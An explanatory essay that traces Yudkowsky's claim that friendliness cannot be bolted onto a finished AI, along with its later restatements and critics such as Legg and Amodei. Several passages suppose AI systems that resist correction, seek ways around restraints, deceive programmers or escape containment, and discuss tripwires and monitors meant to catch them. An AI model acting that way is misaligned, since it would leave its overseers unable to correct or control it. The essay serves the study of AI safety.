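# Yudkowsky's claim that friendliness cannot be bolted on to a finished AI

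## What did Yudkowsky claim, and why?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for both a powerful artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity and the body of knowledge people would need to build one. Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a book chapter he drafted in 2006, he wrote that Friendly AI is not a module that people can invent when the need arises and then bolt on to a finished design. His claim is narrower than the slogan people usually turn it into, which is to design safety in from the start.

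The remark reflects Yudkowsky's view of how AI will develop. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could do AI research. It could improve its own design, use the improved design to find further improvements, and so on over many rounds. This is recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 as an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected it to bring a fast takeoff, or "FOOM", in which AI would go from roughly human to far superhuman ability too quickly for people to correct mistakes on the way. Hanson and Yudkowsky argue opposite sides of that forecast in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

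In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compares an AI on the verge of takeoff with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. Fermi's team slowly added uranium and graphite until k could reach 1.0006, and the intensity of the reaction then doubled every two minutes. Self-improvement could have a similar threshold. If each improvement led to 0.9994 further improvements on average, progress would die out, but at 1.0006 it would keep accelerating. The comparison explains how steady work can produce a sudden change, but it isn't evidence that AI research has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no confirmed theory for calculating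 one. He assumes large jumps partly because he finds them probable and partly out of caution, since an AI that stays friendly through a fast takeoff should also stay friendly through a slow one.

Yudkowsky came to his view of safety in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) already planned for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours and for a first version free of unrecoverable errors. He was less strict about timing then. His institute's recommendations included design features that AI projects might soon need "to ensure forward compatibility", which suggests preparing an early AI so that fuller friendliness could follow. But he was not sure that any programming or training done early could give lasting structures to a system that was too simple when it took off. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back in late 2002 at his AI proposals of 1997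 and realising that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have ended in disaster. Noticing the problem of friendliness had not slowed him down in 2001, but now he resolved to stop, to admit "I don't know how to do this yet", and not to proceed until he knew it was safe. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, disputed the idea of solving safety before proceeding in the essay's comments.

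### The sentence and its setting

The sentence about the module comes late in the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006), in a section on making progress on Friendly AI. The section opens with the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which contains the first recorded use of the phrase "artificial intelligence". The proposers hoped to work on language, creativity, invention and self-improvement, but did not mention safety. Yudkowsky wrote that, fifty years later, AI researchers still did not regard friendliness as part of the problem.

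His explanation, which he called speculation from personal discussions, was that the field had promised human-level machines, failed in public, and developed a taboo against claiming any ability it could not demonstrate with running code. People who said they studied Friendly AI therefore seemed to be boasting that they had a design powerful enough to need it.

Yudkowsky thought this was bad logic and bad policy. He argued that if somebody one day builds an AI powerful enough to need friendliness, and it really is friendly, then someone must already have spent years working on friendliness. Friendly AI, he wrote, is "not a module you can instantly invent at the exact moment" it is first needed and then "bolt on to an existing, polished design" that stays "otherwise completely unchanged".

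Strictly, the sentence denies only that one can improvise friendliness at the last minute ("instantly", "exact moment") while leaving the rest of the system as it was ("otherwise completely unchanged"). Unlike the slogan, it leaves room for a method that researchers prepare over twenty years and then fit to an AI that other people have built, or for a late repair that reworks much of the design.

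Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) printed the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* without this sentence or the discussion of taboos that leads up to it. The printed text goes straight from the lack of literature on friendliness to the weaknesses of existing techniques. The draft still circulates, including on Yudkowsky's own website, where the chapter is labeled a draft (Yudkowsky, 2007). The printed text keeps a plainer version of the idea, that the mathematics and techniques of Friendly AI "will not materialize from nowhere when needed".

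The slogan combines three claims: research on friendliness needs years of lead time, the strongest existing AI techniques may be unsuited to it, and friendliness is a property of the whole design rather than a part of it. Yudkowsky argues for each separately.

### Years of lead time

Yudkowsky argues that work on friendliness should start early because better hardware steadily reduces the understanding people need to build an AI. Natural selection is his extreme case, since it produced human intelligence by brute force, with no understanding. He sees no obvious reason why more computing power would help make an AI friendly, so waiting makes it easier to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI, the one combination he calls unacceptable. He also doesn't expect much warning. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before Fermi's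 reactor.

Knowledge of friendliness, by contrast, grows at the speed of human learning. In the draft, Yudkowsky cites a "ten-year rule" that nobody excels in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart, for example, began composing at four but took another thirteen years to write outstanding symphonies. The relevant knowledge was spread across decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory and other disciplines, and no curriculum brought it together. Money would not speed this up. If a foundation offered a hundred million dollars for work on the subject, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the likely result would be a mess of false solutions.

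Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that in 2006 the field knew too little to make progress. He answered that people should then try to remedy their ignorance as fast as possible, because the risk would not go away in the meantime. The ten-year rule concerns individual skill, so it is weak evidence about how long a whole field needs. But the general point that hard research takes years is modest, and it bears only on when the research must begin, not on when developers put the results into a system.

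### Techniques that may not serve

The draft and the printed chapter single out two techniques that decades of small adjustments had made powerful. One is the neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training many simple connected units on examples. Neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems. Users cannot tell how a neural network reaches its decisions.

Yudkowsky illustrates why this would matter with a story earlier in the chapter. The US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took a hundred photographs of tanks among trees and a hundred of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and found it classified the rest perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns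 that the story may be apocryphal, because he could find no first-hand report, but says such failures are a real concern in practice. People who cannot see what a network has learned can judge it only by its behaviour, and good behaviour in tests is compatible with both the intended goal and any other goal that gives the same results under test conditions.

His other example is evolutionary programming, in which programs vary at random and the better performers survive into the next round. The resulting code does what the programmer asked "most of the time, under the tested circumstances", but it may also do something else. Yudkowsky objects to this inexactness and calls the technique "intrinsically unsuited" to Friendly AI. He says only that neural networks cannot "easily" be made transparent. A good method for reading what happens inside a network would answer that objection.

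These examples lead him to what he calls the nightmare scenario, in which the field ends up with a catalogue of mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that combine to yield an unfriendly AI but cannot be used to build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work. He limits the verdict to the requirements of Friendly AI "as I currently see them".

Yudkowsky compares the situation with the Y2K problem. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs could not tell 2000 from 1900. This is a good example of failing to foresee later design requirements, but programmers did successfully change how finished systems handled dates. Yudkowsky himself says that the fix was very expensive and that the problem was not a global catastrophe. The analogy therefore supports the view that retrofitting is expensive, but not the view that it fails.

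Y2K was also an unusually favourable case for late repair. Everyone knew the deadline, the fault was easy to describe, and engineers could test a repair by setting the clock forward. They could still patch any program that failed in January. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nobody knows the date or has a full description of friendliness, and test results from a weak AI may not hold for a strong one. Programmers can change the AI's code without its consent while they are still smarter than it is. Once it surpasses them, it may resist correction and, he thinks, would probably win. His case against late repair has to rest on these premises, because Y2K doesn't support it.

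### A property of the whole design

Yudkowsky states the third claim most directly in another 2008 essay, *Ghosts in the Machine*. He writes of building a Friendly AI, "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI." He contrasts this with a selfish AI controlled by "a special extra conscience module" that overrides its natural impulses.

This view rests on his idea of an optimization process, a system that steers the world towards a small region of the possible outcomes, called its optimization target. When a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, you can predict that you will arrive even though you cannot predict the turns. A Friendly AI is a powerful optimization process whose target is good for people. All its decisions come from the program that computes them, so it has no prior impulses for a conscience to restrain unless the developers have built some in.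 If they have, the system will also look for ways round the restraint, and "no system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security". Yudkowsky adds in the draft that even speaking of capability and motive as two separate things, though useful, means thinking of the AI as if it were human.

The chapter's main example of technical failure is almost a literal bolt-on. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more complex machines as their emotional values. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if such a recogniser also responded to a tiny picture of a smiley face. A weak AI could satisfy it only by making people smile, as its makers intended, but a superintelligent one might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. The recogniser would appear to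 work throughout development and fail once the AI around it had become more capable than its makers. Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. By then he had moved to a different proposal, in which expressions of human agreement reinforce the recognition of happiness.

Yudkowsky's own 2001 scheme suggests a limit to the claim. It separated the content of friendliness, meaning the right decisions in particular cases, from the structure that makes an AI want to learn that content. He likened the architecture to a funnel through which programmers pour moral complexity into the AI. Under this scheme, programmers can add much of the content late, and only the funnel has to be in place beforehand. If friendliness is a property of the whole design in this sense, the rest of the AI must be able to take in a goal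 and keep it. That is demanding, but it doesn't require safety features in every component from the first day.

### A billion self-modifications

The hard part for an AI that rewrites itself is keeping its goal. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI has to improve itself many times, and every round must "precisely preserve a stable optimization target". He does not expect an AI to change its goals merely because it can. By analogy, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people live. The danger he sees is that an AI will change its goals by mistake. His model for avoiding such mistakes is how engineers verify a computer chip with 155 million transistors, which they cannot patch after manufacture. An engineer picks the intermediate steps, a program finds a formal proof of each, and a simple checker verifies the result, which makes a proof of ten billion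 steps as reliable as a proof of ten.

He later explained why he set the standard so high, in a reply to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute's strategy. The post argued that a project with no friendliness requirement would probably finish before a provably friendly one, that a fast takeoff was uncertain, and that even a provably friendly design would suffer errors in implementation. It concluded that simpler safety measures also deserved some effort. Yudkowsky answered that he was not seeking perfect safety, but worried that each self-modification might carry a small, independent chance of damaging the goal system, which would make failure almost certain over a billion modifications.

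The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that one self-modification corrupts the goal, and n the number of self-modifications. The chance that the goal survives them all is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). For n = one billion:

| Chance of corruption at each change (p) | Expected number of corruptions (pn) | Chance that the goal survives |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 1,000 | practically zero |
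| one in a billion | 1 | about 37% |
| one in a trillion | 0.001 | about 99.9% |

Yudkowsky wrote that "any" such probability would add up to roughly 1, which is too strong, as the last row shows. The total depends on how p compares with one in a billion. But error rates that low are very hard to establish by testing, since observing them would take billions or trillions of trials. Proof looks more promising, and he noted that self-modification at first takes place inside a computer chip, where events are highly deterministic.

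The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the AI's method of checking its changes is unsound and will ruin the goal, and that a sound method never fails. The goal then has a 99% chance of surviving, whether the AI modifies itself a thousand times or a billion. Yudkowsky's remedy likewise replaces a risk that recurs at every modification with one that the developers take once.

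The formula also leaves out correction. An AI whose goals are still mostly intact has a reason to look for damage and undo it. If it reverses all but one in a million corruptions, an error rate of one in a million has the effect of one in a trillion. The number of changes matters as much as the error rate. Over a thousand self-modifications, an error rate of one in a million leaves the goal a 99.9% chance of survival. Only changes that affect the goal carry this risk, so the separate goal component that Yudkowsky rejects would have an advantage if the AI seldom modified it, unless changes elsewhere altered how the AI interpreted the goal.

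This arithmetic is the same whether friendliness is built in from the start or added later, since it has to survive the same changes either way. It is still relevant to bolting on, because the machinery that must protect the goal is the same machinery the AI uses to rewrite itself, and developers cannot supply that by attaching something to the outside.

Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong about "plug-in" approaches. He imagined finding a method so exactly right that it would work on top of an AI not designed to permit it, which he compared to making Google Maps play chess with its route-search algorithm. He wrote that such a discovery would come from solving an isolated subproblem and knowing that the solution worked, not from overall schemes that seemed to have a 40% chance of working. He predicted that people who worked this way would soon give up on plug-ins, because a plug-in would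 look harder than building the surrounding AI themselves. In the same discussion he accepted a limited role for added safeguards, such as a tripwire that halts an AI when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. The tripwire would be useful for warning them early enough to abandon the whole approach, and he thought it suicidal to correct the fault and carry on.

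## How has the claim been repeated since 2008?

In 2010, two years after the chapter appeared in print, a new edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* stated Yudkowsky's claim in words close to the slogan. In it, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit him with the view that friendliness "should be designed in from the start". Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quotes the passage to explain the idea. Russell and Norvig add that designers should expect their own designs to have flaws and the robot to learn and evolve. They conclude that people need to set up checks and balances under which AI systems can evolve, and give the systems utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) that stay friendly as the systems change.

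Russell and Norvig's paraphrase keeps the idea that friendliness belongs to the whole design, but leaves out the years of lead time and the warning that the strongest techniques may be unsuitable. Yudkowsky's draft ruled out only last-minute improvisation, while Russell and Norvig state a rule about when designers should begin. They also define friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", which is weaker than reliably acting for humanity's good. Their demand for utility functions that survive change matches the chapter. Their checks and balances fit less well, since Yudkowsky relied on the AI's goals and put little trust in restraints.

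In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Yampolskiy and Fox turned the claim into a rule about which research is acceptable. They argued that the safety mechanism in an AI's first version must still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. Like Yudkowsky, they expected a smarter AI to get round any restraint, so they said it needs "safe and stable end-goals from the beginning". They called it unethical to do AGI research "without careful safety design in advance". They proposed expert boards that would review AI projects and could supervise, defund or ban those that might lead to AGI.

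This version comes directly from Yudkowsky. His institute issued the paper, Fox was a research associate there, and the paper cites the 2008 chapter. Yampolskiy and Fox repeat his claims that safety work must start early and that it must shape the whole design, but the obstacles they discuss are mathematical. Löb's theorem, for example, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that it is sound, which may stop an AI from proving its successor safe. They also say that one added-on safeguard, sealing an AI inside isolated hardware, might help until the AI becomes superhuman.

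### Security mindset

MIRI increasingly explained the problem through computer security. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, urged researchers to adopt what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier calls the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail. One of Schneier's examples is a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering the ants by mail. Schneier noticed that the manufacturer would send live ants to any address written on the card.

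In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue published by MIRI, Yudkowsky explains why security differs from ordinary reliability. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has roughly a 1 in 10^2300 chance of causing trouble, so testing a billion random inputs a second would not expose the fault before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may find a bad input deliberately. An AI that passed every ordinary test could find gaps in its safeguards in the same way, even without being hostile, while searching for the best way to reach its goal.

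Coral distinguishes two levels of skill. Programmers with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block them. They might encrypt the file that holds users' passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, but an attacker might still trick the computer into decrypting the file. Someone with the full security mindset removes the need to assume that nobody can read the file. The computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types.

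Yudkowsky applies the claim to takeoff. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to gain much power overnight, he replied that programmers should not have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, if it improves by more than a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer approves. Developers could add such a stop late, but it would protect them only if the AI did not try to get around it.

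Yudkowsky repeats the claim that friendliness depends on an AI's whole design in *AI safety mindset*, a page on Arbital, a website he helped to found. He makes an AI "that does not want to hurt you" the first line of defence, and a bunker laced with explosives might be a sensible second. He also proposes an "Omni Test" of whether the AI would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its developers have built the wrong AI, even if it is too weak to do harm today.

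One commenter on the page accepts that people should assume a system built to maximise something may do so very well, but finds it much more speculative to assume that training an impressive system may produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter says the page does not defend that step. This is a gap in the argument because the comparison with security is strongest if the AI becomes an adversary, which is part of what the argument needs to establish. The AI researcher Quintin Pope later rejected the comparison more broadly.

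Yudkowsky uses the bolt metaphor again in the second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its staff plan to think about security once they have a prototype and a small pilot market, because they think any earlier plan would be speculation. When Amber asks how hard it would be to add security, Coral answers that robustness "isn't the kind of property you can bolt onto software as an afterthought". Coral's answer omits the qualifications from 2006 and is the closest Yudkowsky comes to the slogan.

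Coral's reason is that an attacker can use every exposed part of a system and every part that those parts touch. Adding a password lock to an insecure operating system leaves its other weaknesses in place. She expects a secure version of a novel project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than a careless version built with the same people and tools. Careful work will always be slower, because anyone who finds a quick way to do it can go faster still by leaving out the care. A rival who postpones security therefore reaches the market first.

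She also doubts that late advice can rescue such a project. She puts the drone company's odds of failure at a million to one, and supposes that good advice makes the odds of success five times better. The chance of success then rises from about 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same advice would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. The "logistic success curve" in the title refers to this pattern, in which help matters most to projects whose foundations are already reasonable.

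All these figures are a fictional character's guesses, and Coral's position is less strict than her tone. She would accept a written plan that postponed some of the security work, as long as it listed the work and a due date for each part. She also thinks that fixing bugs as they appear is often right for software that holds no money or valuable data and cannot injure anyone. A commenter who had worked in fraud prevention made a similar point about banks, which tolerate some fraud every year because they can absorb the loss. The case against late security therefore depends on how much damage the first failure does.

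### The first critical try

Yudkowsky made that condition central to *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in 2022 and that MIRI hosts with a newer introduction. He argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they would not survive a failure at that level. He does not think the problem is impossible. With unlimited retries, he writes, people would work out which ideas succeed within a hundred years, and with a textbook from a century in the future they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

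Russell and Norvig's paraphrase requires friendliness at the start of the design, whereas *AGI Ruin* sets a later deadline, before the AI becomes dangerous. Developers could meet that later deadline by making a finished but still harmless system friendly, provided that the friendliness lasted as the system grew more capable.

Yudkowsky doubts that present methods can achieve this. Developers train a system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting it. They cannot train an AI this way if its mistakes would kill them, so they have to train a weaker one and hope that it still behaves well in conditions it has never encountered. Some problems, such as deliberately deceiving its programmers, may not appear until the AI is capable enough. Others may return after a first patch seems to have fixed them. Developers also have no general way to put a particular goal into the system or to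 check that it is there.

He adds that ability should carry over to new situations more readily than good aims do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that passes every test. As evidence, he points out that natural selection favoured people for passing on their genes, yet their descendants invented contraception. He says this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence, so it illustrates the danger better than it shows how likely it is.

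Yudkowsky now gives more prominence to the claim about unsuitable techniques than he did in the 2008 chapter, and he has lowered his standard of success. In 2008 he asked for proof that a goal would survive a billion modifications. He would now accept a powerful AGI that did some decisive piece of work with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Systems that nobody designs

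Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated both ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, describes a point at which an AI becomes able to kill people or resist being aligned. Developers have to align the AI before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterward, in conditions they could never fully test.

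The newer emphasis is that developers "grow" modern AIs through training rather than write them. According to another page of the supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, such a mind is likely to steer towards something strange that its makers never intended. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon with anything like modern methods "would be a death sentence".

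Monitoring is an obvious safeguard to add to such a system. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that measurements are little use without a theory of what they mean, and they think AI alignment has no such theory yet. Their example is the Titan submersible. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges recorded a lasting change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. Several more dives went well before the vessel imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board. But OceanGate had also fired its director of marine operations after he refused to approve crewed tests without a scan of the hull, so the disaster is at least as good an example of managers overruling an expert.

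Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the lead-time claim here as a judgement on the whole field, which they compare to alchemy. If alchemists in 1100 had offered half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked. On this account, developers of a grown system do not design its goals at any stage, so the advice to design safety in has lost most of its practical meaning. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reports that Yudkowsky and Soares call instead for "unprecedented collective action" to avoid disaster.

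### The engineering maxim

The slogan also has a history independent of Yudkowsky. In 1970 a US Defense Science Board task force under the computer scientist Willis Ware concluded that satisfactory security controls were a problem of system design. Security specialists have taught versions of that lesson ever since. In *Security Mindset*, a specialist who writes as elspood recalls telling software developers that "security doesn't happen by accident" and now applies the phrase to AGI. The concern with AGI links elspood to Yudkowsky's debate, but elspood learned the principle over two decades of attacking and defending computer systems.

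Stuart Russell's comparison with bridges likewise rests on ordinary engineering. He points out that civil engineers have no separate speciality for building bridges that don't fall down, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. Russell knew Yudkowsky's chapter, and his comparison answers its complaint that AI researchers did not regard friendliness as part of their problem. The comparison does not depend on a fast takeoff or a hostile AI. Yudkowsky instead complains in *AGI Ruin* that AI developers take less care than bridge builders, and on Arbital he treats bridges as the easier problem, since most competent bridge designs work. Engineers also strengthen old bridges against earthquakes, so Russell's comparison supports making safety part of the job more than it supports ruling out later additions.

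"Safety by design", as regulators use it, belongs to the same engineering tradition. In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors online, for example, the European Commission asks platforms to build privacy, safety and security into their services. The phrase follows older rules on product safety and "data protection by design", and concerns known harms to users. A company can comply by changing a service it already runs, which is a very different task from giving a self-improving AI a stable goal.

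A related belief in software engineering is that defects take more effort to fix the later people find them. Tim Menzies and colleagues tested it in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), using records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The teams' method required them to log their defects and the time they spent on each. The researchers compared the effort of fixing defects soon after they arose with that of fixing them in later phases of the same kind of work. Late repairs did not take consistently or substantially more effort. The researchers suggested that the effect might be a relic of older practice that now appears only in some projects.

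This finding undermines the general rule that late repair is expensive, at least for disciplined teams. It is much weaker evidence about security, because a team can fix many separate defects cheaply and still have a system whose basic structure is unsafe. The programmers in the study could also read their code, change the faulty part and test it again, which developers cannot do with a trained network. Yudkowsky's argument also concerns a failure that would leave nobody to make the repair.

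## What have critics said, and how were they answered?

Yudkowsky's early critics mostly agreed with him that a powerful AI could be dangerous. They disagreed with him about whether anyone could solve friendliness before building the AI, and whether safety research could help a project that had started without it. Later critics, writing once neural networks could hold a conversation, also doubted that trained systems have the faults he expected.

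### Shane Legg on who finishes first

In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg questioned Yudkowsky's plan, as he understood it, to find an extremely robust solution to friendliness before building a powerful AGI. He thought researchers who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to build one before anyone else.

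Yudkowsky answered that these were not two separate jobs. He wrote that problems in Friendly AI are AGI problems with large parts of the range of possible designs ruled out as unstable. "Do the right thing", he added, "is not a module, it is the AI." On the race, he said that a hard problem does not get easier because a rival is about to finish, and that a team without enough time to solve it fails.

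Legg replied that this didn't change his point. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it was unlikely to finish first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Legg wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. Most AI researchers he talked to thought the subject was nuts. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety.

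In the thread under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov gave the fullest answer to this, and Yudkowsky endorsed it, joking that Nesov must be channeling him. Nesov argued that no one could get a Friendly AI by hacking an AGI design at the last minute or adding a "Friendliness module", because the target was too small for partial efforts to count. He compared it to a 150-bit key. Someone who has 100 bits and finds ten more still can't open the lock. The ten extra bits do make a random guess about a thousand times likelier to succeed, but its chance is still only about one in a trillion. The comparison works only if anything short of a complete solution to friendliness is worthless, and Legg, in preferring the less dangerous machine, assumes that a partial solution has some value.

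Legg then asked for a concrete case in which Nesov would not want to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov partly conceded, saying he saw nothing wrong with developing a Friendly AI from somebody else's AGI design, provided that the project halted deployment in the meantime. Yudkowsky's 2006 sentence does not rule out this kind of late addition, which depends on the leading project agreeing to stop.

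Yudkowsky hoped there was an upper limit to how clever people could be and still charge ahead, and he called this hope the last thread on which "our doom now hangs". A later commenter pointed out that oil executives are clever and effective but seem more willing than most people to risk other people's lives. Institutions can also push people to take risks they would not choose on their own.

Legg turned his view into a funding plan, which the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes. He thought betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail. He proposed a kind of venture capital company that would back several AGI teams and drop those that made no progress, while other people developed general safety ideas in the background. When one team began making serious progress, everyone would focus on making its design as safe as possible.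 The plan provides the years of lead time that Yudkowsky asked for but applies the results to an existing design.

Legg co-founded DeepMind the following year and, according to TIME, has led its technical safety team for AGI. Legg (2023), in *System Two Safety*, suggested that the best way to build a safe AGI may be "to do the obvious thing". He asked that the AGI be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person, which is a much weaker requirement than a proof that a goal will survive a billion self-modifications.

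### The 2013 conversation

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 meeting at which three sceptics questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The sceptics were Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning; Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

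Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing "a random AGI project 30 years from now" results that would make its AI safe. Some technique might turn an arbitrary powerful AI into a friendly one, but he didn't know what it would be and wasn't counting on it. He expected success only from a project that had worked with great concern for safety "from the ground up".

Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start requires the least technical work, but then someone has to persuade the builders to do it. Steinhardt did not estimate how steeply the amount of work rises with delay, and his view allows that adding safety late could take more work than anyone could finish in time.

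Amodei asked which parts of an AI had to be safe. People build image-recognition programs without any thought for safety, and nobody can follow in detail how they work. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained such a program, since the AI could learn the program's limitations. He imagined 80 modules stacked like Lego and asked at what level the system's overall goals begin to matter. Yudkowsky seemed to claim that they matter at the lowest level, and Amodei could not see why.

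Yudkowsky's reply was less strict than Amodei expected. He wanted the most rigour in the parts that let the AI modify itself or that directly control its conduct, because an error there could permanently distort its purpose. Parts that only form beliefs could be built less rigorously. Mathematical proofs could come from almost any component, short of a hostile superintelligence able to escape its container, because the AI can check a proof whatever its source. He was "basically happy" to put a learned vision system into a Friendly AI if the developers understood the learning algorithm and the system made no decisions. He accepted the statistical machine learning of the day on similar terms, though he would worry about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

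Yudkowsky still thought the order of the work mattered. In his view, a friendly architecture shows designers where they can use whatever works. He was "much gloomier" about starting with whatever works and then trying to put a friendly architecture on top. He thought designers might be able to reuse individual pieces of a finished AI in a friendly AI (FAI), but probably couldn't "slide FAI on top" of the whole.

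This is Yudkowsky's clearest account of what he thinks people can and cannot add late, and he concedes a good deal to Amodei in it. But he assumes that beliefs and decisions sit in separate components. In a current language model, a single trained network supplies both knowledge and behavior, so developers can't easily be rigorous about one and relaxed about the other. Yudkowsky did not anticipate this. When neural networks came up, he remarked that they had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around".

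Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but objected that these were so hard that a small team had essentially no chance of solving them by theory alone. He thought better AI would make them easier by orders of magnitude, so the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". He had in mind a tool like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driver to decide.

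Yudkowsky worried that people would follow such advice without understanding it. Suppose they ask an AI to design a protein factory that will help cure malaria. The design also contains the seed of a second, smaller AI, labeled a "malaria efficiency cure efficiency enhancer". The explanation is too long to follow, so they build the whole design. Amodei answered that people could ask the AI to predict what would happen with and without each component, and comparing the predictions should reveal the plan. The example is dangerous only if the tools for inspecting the AI are poor. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the disagreement.

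Steinhardt also asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs, since an AI with the right procedure for working out what people want could learn its values as it learns anything else. Yudkowsky gave the reason he later repeated in *AGI Ruin*: "with beliefs, reality bites back", but nothing corrects values in the same way. If a fault changes 10% of an AI's utility function, the AI gets no evidence that anything is wrong, even though the other 90% is intact. He expected finding the right procedure to be a tenth of the work. The rest would be building an AI in which the procedure kept working through self-improvement.

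The asymmetry is real, but it shows only that the world won't correct an AI's values by itself. Developers can correct them by penalising bad conduct, as parents and employers do, as long as they can recognise that conduct and still have the power to change the system. Yudkowsky doubts that developers will keep either ability with an AI smarter than they are.

### Imperfect safeguards in parallel

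Nine months before that meeting, the LessWrong post *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* had proposed a compromise in which Yudkowsky's institute would continue with its theory while other researchers developed safeguards for the untidy AI that less careful teams would probably build first. The safeguards might include ways to contain an AI before takeoff.

The post illustrated the choice with invented odds. Suppose theorists have a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, while another approach has a 40% chance of producing safeguards that work 40% of the time, or a 16% chance of success overall. If the two efforts are independent, pursuing both gives about a 24% chance that at least one succeeds, which is the best argument for working in parallel.

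The post accepted that a very fast takeoff would change the answer. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to follow the first AGI, only a rigorous theory would be worth pursuing, however poor its chances. Under the same invented odds, safeguards that help only in a slow takeoff match the theory's 10% chance of success if a slow takeoff is 62.5% likely, and do worse if it is less likely.

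Yudkowsky replied that small risks compound over many self-modifications. If he is right, a safeguard cannot keep a 40% chance of working on an AI that keeps rewriting itself. His reply is weaker against safeguards meant for the period before takeoff, such as the tripwires he was willing to accept.

### Critics from the machine-learning era

Paul Christiano had attended the institute's workshops and later led alignment research at OpenAI. In 2016 he argued that people might build AGI by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called the result "prosaic" AGI and urged researchers to work out how to align it. He thought they could start at once with real examples, because they knew roughly what such a system would look like. If they found that nobody could align it, AI developers would have a strong reason to agree to hold back.

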